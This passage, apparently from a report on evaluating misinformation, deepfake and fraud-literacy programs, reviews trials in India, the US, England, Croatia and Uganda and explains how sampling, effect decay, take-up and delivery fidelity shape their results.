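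This is better evidence of a hidden split than most trials offer, because Badrinathan predicted the moderator. But the split was not significant for stories that favored the BJP's opponents. People also identified about 10 of the 12 false stories on average, which left little room for improvement. Badrinathan recommends repeating the test outside an election, when party loyalty may matter less.

In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 583 villages in Bihar, with 13,592 students in grades 8 to 12, to classes on misinformation or on conversational English. The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks and focused on health. Afterwards, students who took it were better than those in the English classes at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. Four months later, a smaller follow-up found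 a gain of 0.31 standard deviations on political stories, which the course had not covered.

The effect did not differ noticeably between students from BJP households and others. This counts only somewhat against the split in the earlier trial, because Amar and colleagues could not ask families which party they supported. They estimated it from what local leaders said about how each subcaste voted, and a measure this rough could easily hide a real difference.

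Length alone may not explain why six hours of teaching worked and one hour failed, because the six-hour classroom trial also had younger students, trained teachers, classmates, a government certificate and a less divisive subject. Only a trial that randomly varied the length could show how much the extra hours contributed. A planned study in Brazilian public schools will at least compare two ways of teaching media literacy, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

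Amar and colleagues also report that the course made boys, but not girls, more willing to act against misinformation, for instance by volunteering to correct rumors in their community. They suggest that conservative gender norms held girls back. The difference between boys and girls was significant for attitudes, such as readiness to correct a friend, but not for the measures of behavior (p = .15), so the trial doesn't show that the course affected boys' and girls' behavior differently.

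The researchers caution against assuming that the course would work as well elsewhere, even in places that resemble Bihar. It may have succeeded partly because good, engaging teaching was so rare there. They see no reason it would fail in places with better schools and more trusted institutions, such as much of Europe and North America, but that is a guess. Only 11.5% of the students in Bihar owned a phone, and a Canadian teenager who has already had several lessons about fake news may have less to gain from another.

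### Who is missing from the trials

A program can work well for the people in its trials and still fail to help those it is meant to protect. Suppose a lesson raises detection of fakes by 10 points among college graduates and does nothing for anyone else. The average gain would be 7.6 points in a trial with the same share of graduates as the Indian online sample, but only 0.6 points in one with the same share as the face-to-face sample.

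If a trial reports separate effects for graduates and non-graduates, a buyer can weight them by the local share of each group to estimate the program's average effect locally. This only works if the trial included enough people from each group, and online survey panels leave out anyone who is not online. Researchers often recruit participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, and Kevin Munger and colleagues described the problem there in the title of a 2018 paper, *Everyone on Mechanical Turk is above a Threshold of Digital Literacy*.

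Online survey panels can match a country's mix of ages and education, as the American sample in the study of Facebook's tips roughly did. But a 75-year-old who regularly completes online surveys is probably not typical of 75-year-olds. Even with home visits in Bihar, only 20% of households had anyone who qualified, because participants needed their own phone, WhatsApp and six months of internet access.

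Older people deserve particular attention in countries like the United States. *Why do people spread false information online* cites research in which people over 65 were by far the most likely to spread material from fake-news sites. A leading hypothesis is that they have weaker digital skills. The pattern may not hold everywhere. In Badrinathan's control group, younger adults and people with more digital literacy were worse at identifying false stories. Organizers should find out which local people tend to believe false stories before choosing whom to teach.

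Reaching those people may take a different kind of program. *Citizens Versus the Internet* warns that formal courses are slow and unlikely to engage older people, and recommends adding simple rules that anyone can apply. However, *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* reports a benefit from teaching them. Schoolchildren might also pass lessons on to their parents. In the Bihar classroom trial, students took handouts and homework home, and their parents, who attended no classes, became 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health stories.

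Speakers of smaller languages need evidence in their own language, because the quality of AI-made voices and text varies between languages. Reports of a trial are sometimes wrong about which language its participants spoke. Amar and colleagues say that, among Indians, Facebook's tips helped only English speakers, but the original surveys were in Hindi. A buyer who relied on Amar and colleagues' description would wrongly conclude that nobody had found a benefit in an Indian language.

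What people already know can matter as much as their age or language. *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) tested a brief lesson on spotting deepfakes in ten-second clips, given to some of its 1,361 participants in Switzerland. The lesson had no direct effect, but its impact depended on people's experience with deepfakes and their media literacy, so it seems to have helped only some of them. Because the study examined several kinds of experience and literacy, this pattern could be due to chance, and a new trial should test it. If a lesson helps mainly beginners, it could be worth offering only to them, but if it helps mainly people who are already skilled, it would leave the most vulnerable no better protected.

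### The sample of stories and images

Besides people, trials also sample the stories, images or calls used in the test, usually in far smaller numbers. The test of Facebook's tips included nearly 5,000 Americans but only four false headlines.

Testing only a few false stories can distort the result, because a lesson works better on some than on others. In the Bihar classroom trial, the course reduced belief that cow urine cures COVID-19 by 0.44 standard deviations, but belief that mobile phone towers cause cancer by only 0.18. Suppose the effects on different false stories have a standard deviation of 0.12. The average over four stories then has a margin of error of about 0.12 from the choice of stories alone, and recruiting more students would not reduce it. With 40 stories, the margin would be about 0.04.

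A program's effect can also depend on how plausible the fakes are. In the United States, Facebook's tips reduced belief most in headlines that the control group already found implausible (correlation 0.79). A vendor who tested them on clumsy fakes would therefore get an impressive result that gave little evidence of how well the tips work on convincing ones. The Indian online sample showed no such pattern.

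A program's benefit also depends on the mix of true and false items people see. Guess and colleagues used web browsing records to estimate how the tips would affect people's judgments of the news Americans actually read, most of which comes from well-known outlets. The share of stories judged correctly would rise from 62.9% to 64.6%, a much less striking figure than a 26.5% improvement in discernment.

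Even a large difference between countries can come from the test items. An earlier trial found that *Bad News*, the inoculation game, greatly improved Indian players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while reanalyses of Western trials found no such gain. *Re-examining the bad news game* suggests that the Indian result could be due to the headlines, the players, or the use of one set of headlines before the game and another after it. If the second set was easier, that alone could have produced the gain, much as unequal difficulty distorted the published results for intelligence analysts. The retest of *Bad News* found no evidence of improvement on Indian headlines, so the headlines alone are unlikely to explain the earlier success.

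A buyer should ask how many items the test used, who chose them, and how results varied across items. The most useful test would use a large random sample of the fakes that people in the area have recently encountered, and randomly assign which ones each person sees before and after the lesson.

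## How long the effect lasts

A program can stop working because people forget the lesson or lose the motivation to use it. Even if they remember it well, it may no longer fit the fakes and scams they meet.

Repeating a lesson helps people who have forgotten it, but a lesson that is out of date needs rewriting. To find out which problem a program has, evaluators could randomly assign people to take the lesson a year before a test, just before it, or not at all. Everyone would then judge some fakes from the time when the lesson was written and some made since. With invented figures, the gains over the untrained group might look like this:

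| | Old fakes | New fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Took the lesson just before the test | 13 points | 5 points |
| Took it a year before | 4 points | 1 point |

Here, scores on old fakes fall 9 points after a year of forgetting. A refresher course would add only 4 points on the fakes people now meet, but an evaluator who tested people only on old fakes would recommend the course expecting it to add 9.

### Why effects fade in education

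The effects of educational programs normally fade. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies of programs to improve learning. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations at the end of the program, but only 0.10 in the studies that tested students again, typically three or four months later.

Forgetting is only part of the reason effects fade. Building Blocks, a preschool math program, put children 0.63 standard deviations ahead of a control group by the end of the preschool year. About 40% of that lead remained at the end of first grade and almost none by fourth grade. The children who had taken the program kept improving, but the others improved faster, probably because school taught them much the same things. Forgetting accounted for roughly a quarter of the fade-out in the first year.

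The same thing could happen with AI literacy, as people who never took a course learn about voice clones from the news or from a relative who lost money. In that case the course protected the people who took it some months sooner, which may still be worth something. Evaluators can check for this by reporting both groups' scores, not just the gap between them. In the first study of illustrated tips for spotting AI images, the gap shrank by about 8 points in two weeks. Trained people's scores fell by 6 points and the control group's rose by 2, so if the two sets of images were equally hard, the cause was mostly forgetting.

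In 2017, Bailey and colleagues first described three ways an effect can last. One is to teach a skill that a lesson can change, that matters for later success, and that people would not pick up anyway. They think few skills meet all three conditions, though their list of candidates includes students' beliefs about intelligence, the target of growth mindset lessons. Knowing that AI can imitate a voice probably fails the last condition, because most people will soon hear about it, but a firm habit of calling back to check who is calling might meet it.

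Effects can also last because people's later surroundings support what they learned, which researchers call a sustaining environment. A bank could provide one by asking customers, before every large transfer, whether they have called the recipient back on a known number. The evidence from education is mixed. Head Start, an American preschool program for poor families, raised adult earnings more when courts had also ordered higher spending on the children's later schools. In Denmark, children who had both a preschool program and home visits from nurses did no better than those who had only one of the two. A meta-analysis found that, on average, the quality of later education made almost no difference to how well early gains lasted, although few of the studies had assigned that quality at random.

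The remaining way to make an effect last is to help someone through an "institutional gateway" at the right moment. Bailey and colleagues compare this to a short sprint to catch a train, which then carries you the rest of the way. The growth mindset lesson in the National Study may have worked like this for some students, by encouraging them to enroll in advanced math. Once enrolled, a student stays in the course even if she has forgotten the lesson.

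That enrollment result is exploratory, and the study's main result, for grades, covers only the school year in which students took the lesson. The link with college enrollment four years later, described earlier, did not come from a test of the lesson. Until Dweck's follow-up project has results, the mindset trials are a weak basis for claiming that an hour's lesson affects students for years.

A fraud lesson could easily include a step with a lasting effect. Before the lesson ends, customers could set a limit on transfers from their account or agree on a password with their family. The transfer limit would keep working even after they had forgotten everything else.

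A large immediate effect also doesn't reliably predict a lasting one. In *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that effects on children's skills faded considerably within two years, though some programs still had effects of about 0.04 standard deviations on adult outcomes. Programs with larger initial effects did not reliably have larger effects in adulthood. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) still describe many important questions about fade-out as unresolved after ten years of studying it.

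### A half-life and the price of repetition

In the first study of the illustrated tips, the gain in fakes caught fell from 13 points to 4.9 in 14 days. If the gain shrinks by the same proportion every day, which is called exponential decay, it has a constant half-life:

half-life = 14 × ln 2 ÷ ln(13 ÷ 4.9) = 14 × 0.693 ÷ 0.976 ≈ 10 days

This is a very rough estimate. The 4.9-point gain was not significantly different from zero, so its 95% interval must run from zero or below to about 9.8 or above. At zero the gain would have vanished, and at 9.8 the half-life would be 34 days. Many participants had also dropped out by the second test. The preregistered repeat of the study implies a half-life of about 25 days, and the results for Facebook's tips in the United States imply about 13. Most of the original 13 points also came from people becoming more willing to say "fake", so the ten-day half-life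 may describe that suspicion, and the skill could fade faster or slower.

Even a rough half-life is useful for deciding how often to repeat a lesson. With T days between lessons, the average gain over the year is:

average gain = 13 × (1 − e^(−kT)) ÷ kT, where k = ln 2 ÷ half-life

Suppose each repeat restores the full 13 points and costs $7 per person, as the bank's lesson did once its customers' time was included.

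| Half-life | Average gain, yearly lesson ($7 a year) | Average gain, monthly lesson ($84 a year) | Cost per point, yearly | Cost per point, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.5 points | 5.4 points | $14 | $16 |
| 25 days | 1.3 points | 8.8 points | $5 | $10 |
| 180 days | 7.0 points | 12.3 points | $1 | $7 |

If the effect has a half-life of ten days, people who take the lesson once a year have almost no protection for most of the year. Monthly lessons provide about ten and a half times as much protection for 12 times the money, so the two schedules are similar value, at $16 a point for monthly lessons and $14 for yearly ones. A funder who finds $16 a point too expensive will probably think the same of $14, so the program may not be worth running at either frequency. If the half-life is 180 days, a yearly lesson provides more than half the protection that monthly lessons do, and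 the other eleven lessons together add only 5 points.

Repetition might work better than this if each repeat slows the forgetting, or worse if people stop paying attention by the fourth month.

### Inoculation over a month

The most detailed evidence on decay comes from inoculation research. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans. The experiments tested a text about climate science, the *Bad News* game and a short video on emotionally manipulative language. Some participants got a repeat or a shortened version after about nine days. The table shows effect sizes with 95% intervals.

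| Lesson | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | 0.48 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Game | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | Not measured | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) |

People who read the text had an easier test than those given the others. They read that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing climate change, and were then asked what percentage of climate scientists agree. They only had to remember one fact, whereas players of the game had to judge posts they had never seen.

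The text's effect halved in about eight days and then declined more slowly. At the early rate, only 0.07 would have remained after 29 days, but the actual figure was 0.28. The interval around 0.28 nearly reaches 0.07, so the slowdown may not be real. If it is, a half-life calculated from the first two weeks will underestimate what people retain after a month or two.

The case for repeat lessons is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Reading the text twice clearly improved people's memory of it, but did not significantly increase their resistance compared with reading it once (p = .085). Showing the same video again made almost no difference. A different follow-up video, which explained the technique again without the warnings about manipulation, did better, with an effect of 0.44 after 29 days.

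Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long the effect lasts depends mainly on how well people remember the lesson. People who remembered more did resist manipulation better, but they may simply have been more attentive throughout. The memory explanation also fits poorly with the results for the repeated video, which improved people's memory at least as much as the different follow-up video did but hardly improved their ability to spot manipulation.

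### Tests that act as lessons

In the table, the video's effect falls only from 0.30 to 0.23 in a month, but everyone in that experiment also took a test right after watching, which gave them practice in using what they had just learned. When the team used separate groups and tested each person only once, the effect was no longer significant within two weeks.

In *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) found that 48 hours after watching a video, people who had taken a test immediately after it were better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). Among people who watched the video but did not take the test, the effect was 0.01. A similar experiment with a game gave very similar results.

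An earlier paper from the same research group, *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), fits this pattern. The effect of *Bad News* stayed stable for at least three months in an experiment that tested players regularly. In a second experiment, without regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months. That experiment had only 194 participants, too few to reliably detect an effect size much below 0.4, so some of the benefit may have remained.

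Taking a test right after a lesson may make its effect last longer, so trials that include one could overstate how long many lessons last on their own. Participants in the deepfake tips experiment took a test immediately, so the same tips on a poster might lose half their effect in less than ten days. A program can benefit from this by including the test. If a vendor's trial ended the lesson with ten practice images and ratings without feedback, the public version should too.

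### People who leave before the follow-up

Many participants drop out of long follow-ups. By the 30-day test, about 48% had left the text experiment and 60% had left the video experiment. Those who stayed in the video experiment were 53 years old on average, compared with 46 in two similar experiments that lost fewer people, so the video experiment's one-month result applies mainly to people willing to complete three surveys.

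It is worse when different kinds of people drop out of each group. Suppose a lesson has worn off completely. In both groups, half the people are careful and catch 80% of fakes, and the other half are careless and catch 50%. In the control group, 60% of the careful people and 40% of the careless ones return for the follow-up test, and those who return catch 68% on average. If the lesson bored the careless people, 70% of the careful and only 30% of the careless might return in the lesson group, for an average of 71%. The 3-point difference would look like a lasting effect of the lesson, but it comes entirely from who returned.

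Exactly half of each group returned in this example, so similar dropout rates don't rule out the problem. Maertens and colleagues report that dropout differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups, which is only partly reassuring. Evaluators should also compare the returning members of each group using information collected before the lesson, such as age and scores on a first test. If bias favors the control group instead, a lasting effect can look as if it faded.

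### Fraud lessons after six months

The trial of short online fraud lessons mentioned earlier kept 90% of its participants for six months, and almost the same share in every group. In that trial, reported in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021), nearly 2,000 American adults watched a three-minute video, read the same material as text, or got no lesson. The lessons covered five sales techniques that swindlers use, such as promising huge returns or claiming time is running out. Three months later, half of those who had a lesson got the other version as a reminder.

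Participants rated how likely they would be to invest in fraudulent offers, from 1 to 10. Right after the lesson, the ratings averaged 5.4 in the control group and about 3.1 in the lesson groups. Six months later, they averaged 5.8 in the control group, 5.6 or 5.7 among people who had received one lesson, and 5.2 among those who had also received the reminder. The single lesson no longer had a detectable effect, while the reminder group still showed about a quarter of the original effect. By then, the groups did not differ significantly in their interest in genuine investments, so the reminder had not just put people off investing.

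The journal version, *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (2022), reports that the effects last at least three months only if people get a reminder. The design can't establish that, because at the final test the reminder group had seen its latest lesson three months earlier and the others six months earlier. Nobody measured how much of a single lesson's effect remained after three months.

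The effect of a single lesson may well have lasted as long as the effect of the reminder. It fell from about 2.3 points to about 0.15 in six months. If the decay was exponential, 0.6 points would have remained after three months, almost exactly the reminder group's result. This is only a rough check, because the 0.15 is indistinguishable from zero. But the reminder may have worked as a fresh lesson that wore off at the same rate. If so, a bank would need to keep repeating it.

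Even the reminder group was more interested in the fraudulent offers (5.2) than in the genuine ones (4.6). The reminder also had little effect on the third of participants who scored lowest on cognitive tests.

A trial in Uganda gives more hope of lasting protection. In *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, Bird and Mazer (2026) tested an audio game with 27,162 people who send and store money by phone. Callers followed a couple running a small business through several scams and pressed keys to choose what to do. The game taught them to stop, check through a trusted channel, then refuse or report. Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. They were also saving more by phone, so the game does not seem to have scared them off the service.

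A reduction of that size would let the bank in the earlier example break even, since it needed to prevent 17.5% of a year's losses. But the figure comes from a short policy brief by the people who ran the trial, and the reduction was among users who had recently been scammed. A good test would be to repeat the trial in another country and measure losses from payment records.

Bird and Mazer credit practice for the result. Text-message reminders led trained users to file more fraud complaints but did not help people who had not played the game. This shows that a text message is a poor substitute for the much longer game, but not that practice beats an equally long explanation. The effect of *Bad News*, which also relies on practice, wore off quickly. The Ugandan game's effect may have lasted because the game taught one simple routine that people could use every time a stranger called.

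### When the lesson goes out of date

In the American fraud trial, the six-month results were similar for scam offers that participants had not seen before, so they remembered more from the reminder than a particular advertisement. But the team took those offers from past enforcement cases, and the people who wrote the lesson already knew about them. The results therefore can't show how well the lesson would work against a scam invented afterwards.

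The deepfake tips trial has the same limitation. It used new images from familiar generators, so it tested whether people remembered the tips and could apply them to new images, but not whether the tips would work on newer generators. The results from the two forensic voice examiners described earlier come closer to testing this, because both examiners had professional training before they encountered the newer fakes. They caught far fewer of the newer fakes than the older ones, though two people are a tiny sample.

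Advice about a specific trick may lose its effect sooner than general advice, even when the trick hasn't changed. A review, *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, discusses the trial in which callers warned past fraud victims and later tried a mock scam on them. Warnings about the scam used in the mock attempt seemed to become less effective between two and four weeks, while warnings about a different scam did not. Two time points are weak evidence for a trend, though a buyer might reasonably combine a specific warning about a current scam with a general rule that people can keep using.

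A lesson's effect shrinks as people forget it and as fakes improve, and the two losses multiply. The monthly lesson, whose effect has a 25-day half-life, keeps the average gain at 8.8 points as long as the fakes stay the same. If better generators make half of its remaining clues useless each year, the gain will fall to 4.4 points after one year and 2.2 after two, even if people attend every session. Vendors should therefore say when they last revised a lesson and test it at least yearly on fakes made since then. If a newly trained group does no better than an untrained one on current fakes, the funder can skip the long follow-up and ask for a new lesson.

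### Elections and schools

An election program has to work for only a few weeks. If its effect has a half-life of ten days, a 13-point gain will shrink to about 2 points after four weeks, but a lesson given one week before polling day will still produce a gain of 8 points on the day. The follow-up should take place in the final days of the campaign, using fakes from that campaign and real footage of the candidates. Organizers also have to allow for early voting and for convincing fakes, which may appear a month before the election or the night before.

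The effect of a school course has to last much longer, because a 14-year-old may not vote, open a bank account or get a call from a fraudster for several years. Gains from the Bihar classroom course were still visible four months later, which is encouraging but covers only a small part of that time. Evaluators of school courses should test students the next school year and again near graduation, each time with fakes made since the course. This follow-up is easier in schools than in online panels, since most students are still at the school a year later.

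## Whether the program is delivered as designed at scale

A lesson that works when researchers test it can still fail as a large program. Researchers usually train the teachers and check that they deliver the lesson as designed, but those checks often stop once a government or company buys it for everyone. A teacher short of time may then cut the practice exercise, or an employee may leave the training video running while she answers email.

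### What to record

Implementation fidelity is how closely a program's delivery matches its design. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* divides it into five parts: the content delivered, the amount, the quality of the teaching, how far participants engage, and how much the program differs from what other people get. How to record each part depends on the kind of program.

| Part | School lessons | Staff course | Online campaign |
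|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A log of activities taught, checked by visits to randomly chosen classes | Which modules each employee opened | Which version of the video each person saw |
| Amount | Lessons held, their length, and who was present | Minutes of active use | Seconds watched, and how many times |
| Quality | An observer's score on a checklist | The same for live sessions; a trial run with staff for recorded ones | Whether viewers can follow it on a phone with the sound off |
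| Engagement | Exercises completed | Answers to questions during the course | Skips, and answers to a question in the ad |
| Difference from the control group | What control classes taught on the subject | What the regular security training covers | Similar ads and news that the control group saw |

Attendance is a poor measure of how much of a program students receive. The review *Assessing fidelity measurements in school-based anxiety, depression and suicide prevention programs* did not count it, because a student can be in the room without taking in the content. For online campaigns, the gap between what organizers send out and what people receive can be very large. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) report in *‘Prebunking’ on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* that YouTube showed their videos on manipulation techniques to five million people, of whom one million watched.

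Teachers' own records are inexpensive to collect. Researchers used teacher logs and surveys in a trial of the mindset program Brainology, according to the Institute of Education Sciences. But a teacher who skipped half the lessons may not return the survey, so evaluators also need to visit some classes.

### Take-up and whole classes

If people who decline a program get nothing from the offer, its average effect follows a simple rule:

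effect on everyone offered = take-up × effect on those who take it

The left-hand side is the intention-to-treat effect, and it is the one a funder pays for.

Low take-up makes the effect smaller and much harder to detect. Halving an effect quadruples the sample a trial needs, so a trial that needs 400 people per group with full take-up would need about 1,600 with 50% take-up and 10,000 with 20%.

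Dropping the people who declined the course and comparing only the takers with the control group loses the benefit of random assignment, because the takers may have been more careful to begin with. A better method is to divide the difference in outcomes between the two full groups by the difference in take-up. If 80% of the group offered the course take it, and 30% of the control group find a similar course elsewhere, the divisor is 0.5.

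Another adjustment applies when a trial assigns whole classes, because classmates tend to get similar scores. The required sample grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of students in a class and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. With 50% take-up as well, the required sample rises from 400 students per group to 400 × 4 × 3.4 = 5,440, or about 218 classes.

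Recruiting more classes improves a trial's precision far more than recruiting larger ones. If the intraclass correlation (ρ) is 0.1, a trial with 100 classes can never be more precise than one with 1,000 individually assigned students, however large the classes are.

### The Changing Mindsets trial

When a program fails a trial, its supporters often blame the delivery. Changing Mindsets, the growth mindset program for English primary schools, is a good case for judging when that is fair.

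The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, paid for two trials. The first, in 36 schools, tested the program under the best possible conditions. Training teachers in mindset ideas had no effect on their pupils' progress, according to Tes' *Growth mindset lessons had no impact* (2019). Practical workshops for pupils seemed to add two months of progress, but the gain was not statistically significant.

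The second trial combined teacher training with pupil lessons and delivered them as they would be at scale. It randomly assigned 101 schools, with 5,018 pupils aged 10 and 11, to get the program in the fall of 2016 or after that year's national tests. Teachers had one day of training from educational psychologists. They then gave weekly lessons for eight weeks, for up to two and a half hours a week, and praised pupils for effort and approach instead of ability. External examiners marked the tests the following May. Foliano and colleagues give these results, in standard deviations:

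| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Reading | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.06 |
| Grammar, punctuation and spelling | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| Belief that intelligence can grow | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.57 |

The trial assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils, which made its estimates less precise. Before adjustment for pupils' earlier attainment, the standard error for mathematics was 0.055 with 4,454 pupils. A trial that assigned pupils individually would have needed about 1,300 to reach the same precision.

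Foliano and colleagues have little direct evidence for their claim that they can rule out weak delivery. They visited six schools and watched three lessons, each the last in the series. Only 24 of the 48 treatment schools in the analysis answered the final survey. Teachers also reported that the length and regularity of the sessions varied, as did the number of activities they completed.

The change in pupils' beliefs is much better evidence, because pupils could hardly have changed their minds about intelligence if nobody had taught the lessons. The change was larger than the 0.33 in the American National Study, where lower achievers' grades rose. The evidence is imperfect because about 31% of pupils did not complete the later questionnaire, and teachers gave it out in class, where pupils may have written what they had just learned to say.

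Another explanation is that the control schools were already using the same ideas. Most of their teachers knew the theory, and over a third said they had attended training days on it, according to the original 2019 report, *Changing Mindsets*. But Foliano and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that no teachers had received formal training, and they did not explain the difference. The control schools had also volunteered and paid £500 for mindset training, so their teachers may have been unusually interested in the subject.

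The rule for take-up shows how large an effect each explanation could hide. If only half the treatment pupils got the program, the largest effect in mathematics that fits the data doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. If a third of control pupils already had something just as good, it rises only to 0.09. The trial would provide little evidence only if both were true, because the two groups would then differ in exposure by just 17 percentage points, and an effect as large as 0.35 would be possible. But to produce the 0.42 gap in beliefs with so small a difference in exposure, the program would have had to shift the beliefs of the pupils who got it by about 2.5 standard deviations, which is not credible.

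The program most likely had little or no effect on test scores, though a small benefit for some pupils is still possible. For pupils eligible for free school meals, the interval for reading reaches 0.11, the same size as the effect on lower achievers in the National Study.

Foliano and colleagues prefer to attribute the result to the English school system, which already requires schools to support pupils' personal development. They point to a program in Istanbul that changed beliefs less but raised achievement. They may be right, but the trial cannot test this explanation because every school in it worked under the same national curriculum. The Istanbul result counts against another of their suggestions, that 11-year-olds are too young to benefit, because the Istanbul pupils were also in primary school.

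### When "poorly implemented" is an excuse

Carol Dweck told Tes that she and her colleagues had recognized "large barriers to teacher implementation" years earlier, and that their own studies had taught students directly. This is a fair reason not to judge the online lesson in the National Study by the English result, but a weak defense of the English program, because its teachers did get the message across to pupils.

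Poor delivery can ruin a program. RAND cites a review of more than 200 school prevention programs, which found that implementation quality mattered more to results than any other factor. However, schools that deliver a program well are often better run in other ways, which could explain some of that pattern.

The same problem arises when supporters reanalyze a failed trial using only the schools that delivered the program properly. Suppose a course has no effect, but half of all schools are well run, and their students score 0.2 standard deviations higher than students elsewhere. If only the well-run schools deliver the full course, comparing them with all the control schools will show an apparent benefit of 0.1 standard deviations.

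Evaluators should decide before the trial begins how to measure delivery and how much is enough. The ISRCTN registry's *Changing mindsets to improve pupil attainment* (2016) named test scores as the main outcome in advance but set no threshold for delivery, so anyone could decide afterwards whether the lessons, which varied, had been good enough. The Education Endowment Foundation's *IDEA workshop guide* now asks evaluators and delivery teams to agree at the outset on what counts as fidelity.

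A city that buys a six-lesson course on scams, for example, could count a class as taught if it had at least five lessons and both of its practice calls. It could then require 80% of classes to meet that standard, and send observers to a random sample to check. If only 40% of classes met it and students were no harder to fool, the city could fairly blame poor implementation, and the course would still be largely untested. If 85% met it and students still did not benefit, the course would have failed, and the organizer could not fairly excuse the result by announcing afterward that 95% was necessary.

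Even if a course failed because it was poorly delivered, that explanation is of little use to the city that funded it. If ordinary teachers can't deliver the course with the support in the budget, the city has bought a course that doesn't work. A version with coaching and regular visits might succeed, but it would cost more and need its own trial.

### The Croatian workshops

A program can do harm if it teaches the wrong lesson well. *The Role of AI Literacy and Media Education Interventions in Deconstructing Deepfakes* (Kanižaj and Ciboci Perša, 2026) reports on 35-minute workshops for 118 students in six Croatian secondary schools. Students saw ten deepfakes and learned signs to look for, such as odd eye movements or speech that did not match the lips. They took one test just before the workshop and another right after.

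| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake photo | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| Real photo | 74.6% | 35.3% |
| Deepfake video | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Real video | 72.1% | 58.4% |

After the workshop, students caught slightly more fakes, but nearly two thirds of them called the real photo fake. By the formulas used earlier for image tests, their ability to tell real from fake (d′) fell from 1.6 to 0.8 for photos and from 1.6 to 1.5 for video. Averaged over all four questions, accuracy fell from 78% to 68%.

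Kanižaj and Ciboci Perša nevertheless claim in their abstract an improvement in students' "ability to assess digital authenticity". Students' theory scores rose, and their confidence went from 3.31 to 3.56 out of 5, which partly supports the claim. For the practical questions, the researchers tested only whether scores had risen and got p = .998, which they treat as no evidence of improvement. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 is strong evidence that scores fell. The researchers had predicted that students would become worse at recognizing real content, and they warn other organizers about it, but they also recommend the workshop as a model for other countries.

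The study had no control group and only one question of each kind. If the real photo in the second test looked stranger than the one in the first, that could explain much of the drop. A larger test, with a control group and many more real images, would settle the matter cheaply and should come before any expansion. If Croatia gave the workshop to 100,000 students first, the education ministry could report 100,000 students trained in spotting deepfakes even if the workshop had made them worse at it.

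### Training the teachers

Programs for schools often train teachers and rely on them to pass the material on. Gecker and Bynum (2026), in *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, describe a session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool for a world map, and the audience laughed when it labeled Egypt "Sopth" and Mali "Mail". Bickerstaff, who runs a company that trains schools in using AI, recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children "not to over trust these tools".

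The demonstration is memorable and easy for teachers to repeat, but it works only while the tool makes mistakes that anyone can see. Students might also conclude that AI errors are always this obvious, which would leave them less prepared for a false answer in fluent English.

What students get from such a session depends on what their teachers do next. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the teachers go on to teach the material and cover 60% of it on average. Students would then receive 42% of what the designers intended, and attendance counts from the teachers' session would miss this loss. In the first Changing Mindsets trial, training teachers did nothing for pupils' progress, while direct workshops showed some promise. Tes' *Teaching teachers about growth mindset has little impact on students' progress*, a comment on that trial, concludes that each way of delivering an idea needs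 its own test.

A district could run a randomized trial at little cost. It could train a randomly chosen half of its schools in the fall and the rest in the spring, and test students in all of them over the winter.

### Ten million viewers

The Stanford Social Media Lab ran the largest digital literacy campaign with published figures on its effect, working with Google's Jigsaw unit and MediaWise, a project of the nonprofit journalism organization Poynter Institute. In 2024, they ran 15- and 45-second YouTube advertisements that taught older adults to check a claim on other sites, follow links back to the original source and search for where an image came from.

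Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Digital Literacy Interventions Build AI Know-how?* reports that the videos reached more than 10 million viewers and improved digital literacy at a cost of $0.22 per person. *The Stanford Social Media Lab's Ryan Moore Earns Doctorate for Digital Literacy*, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement of the doctoral dissertation on this work, says a field study on YouTube indicates that the skills of roughly 300,000 older Americans improved markedly. That is about 3% of the people reached.

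Neither account says what counted as an improvement or how long it lasted. It is also unclear whether the $0.22 is the cost per viewer or per person who improved. If it is per viewer, the campaign cost about $2.2 million, or about $7 for each person who improved. If it is per person who improved, the campaign cost about $66,000.

Either figure is possible. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions* (2022) analyzed 819 randomized experiments on public health advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns reached 2.1 billion people, shifted their beliefs by about 1%, and cost about $3.41 per person influenced. The Stanford videos would cost about twice as much at $7, and far less at $0.22. A funder should ask which figure is correct before comparing the campaign with anything else.

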